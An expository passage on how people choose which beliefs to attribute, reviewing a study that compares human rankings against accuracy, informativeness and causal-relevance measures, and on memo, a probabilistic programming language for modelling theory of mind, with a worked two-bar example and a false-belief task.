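### Which beliefs people mention

A true belief sentence can still be an odd thing to say. If someone walks to box 1 to look for a blue key, "She thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains the walk. "She believes that box 2 is empty" may be just as true, but explains it less well. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, asked 41 people to rank three statements about a player's beliefs by which they would be most likely to give. (The paper gives the number of scenarios as both 18 and 21.) They compared the rankings with three measures:

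- Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given the player's moves.
- Informativeness is how much the statement changes the beliefs of a listener who sees the maze but has drawn no conclusions from the moves. If this listener gives the statement probability p, the measure equals log(1/p), so surprising statements score highest.
- Causal relevance combines the chance that the player would have acted differently without the belief and the chance that the player would have acted the same way with it. It also takes into account how expected the belief was. A belief that the player was bound to have, such as that an opened box is empty, scores zero.

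Accuracy alone correlated at 0.36 with the average human rankings, and informativeness alone at 0.43. Together they reached 0.68. Causal relevance alone reached 0.81, and adding the other two raised this only to 0.82. The rankings of one half of the participants correlated at 0.94 with those of the other half.

The experimenters chose only plausible statements, so the low figure for accuracy does not mean that people are indifferent to truth. The study also does not cleanly separate causal relevance from the other measures, since rankings by causal relevance had a correlation of 0.81 with rankings by accuracy and informativeness combined. But it shows why one cannot infer truth conditions directly from what people choose to say, since they may not mention a belief that meets the threshold if it explains nothing.

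The causal measure also failed in a case where the player walked to box 3. It gave a low score to the statement that the player believed a red key was in box 2 or box 3, because a rational player with that belief would have checked box 2 first, since it was closer. Participants ranked the statement higher. They may have allowed for imperfect planning, or they may have read the statement as "she thinks it is in box 2, or she thinks it is in box 3".

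### Theories of mind as programming languages

A fixed set of belief operators gives truth conditions for sentences, but does not describe how agents form beliefs or act on them. The program that infers the player's beliefs has to supply that description separately. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that a person's general understanding of other minds is like a small programming language, in which each social situation is a program. Its example is memo, an existing language with statements such as "thinks", "knows", "observes", "wants" and "chooses".

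Suppose Ali is equally likely to go to either of two bars, and Zoe wants to meet him but does not know which he has chosen. In memo, one can write:

```
Zoe: thinks[ Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=1) ]
Zoe: chooses(c in Bars, wpp=exp(E[10 if c == Ali.b else 0]))
```

"wpp" means "with probability proportional to", and E is an expectation. Meeting Ali is worth 10 to Zoe, so each bar has an expected value of 5. She picks each with probability ½, and they meet half the time.

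If the programmer leaves out E, memo rejects the program because Zoe's choice would depend on where Ali actually is, which she does not know. A general probabilistic language accepts the corresponding mistake. It weights the outcomes where Zoe and Ali meet by e¹⁰ and the others by 1, so the chance of meeting is above 0.9999. The rules of memo therefore let agents act only on what they believe.

"Thinks" statements in memo can be nested to any depth, so memo supports the nested queries that the epistemic language of thought lacks. A program can also return one agent's expectation of another's degree of belief, so memo covers averages as well as thresholds.

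Changing the language gives a different theory of mind. Chandra and colleagues describe "memo-junior", a version of memo that has "knows" but not "thinks" or "observes". In a classic experiment, a child sees that a sweet box contains a pencil and must predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Memo can represent the friend's false belief that the box contains sweets, but in memo-junior the friend can only know the real contents, so the program predicts "a pencil", as three-year-olds do.

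This reverses the order of definition in the epistemic language of thought, where "knows" is belief plus truth. In memo, "knows" gives an agent direct access to a fact, and "thinks" is the more complex addition. Direct access is closer to what the maze participants seemed to expect of knowledge, although Chandra and colleagues do not test memo on those ratings. They support memo with worked examples and published findings about children, and present it as one candidate among many. A memo program can calculate that Zoe gives probability 0.7 to Ali being at a certain bar, but whether the English sentence "Zoe thinks he is there" is true still depends on a threshold or some other truth clause.
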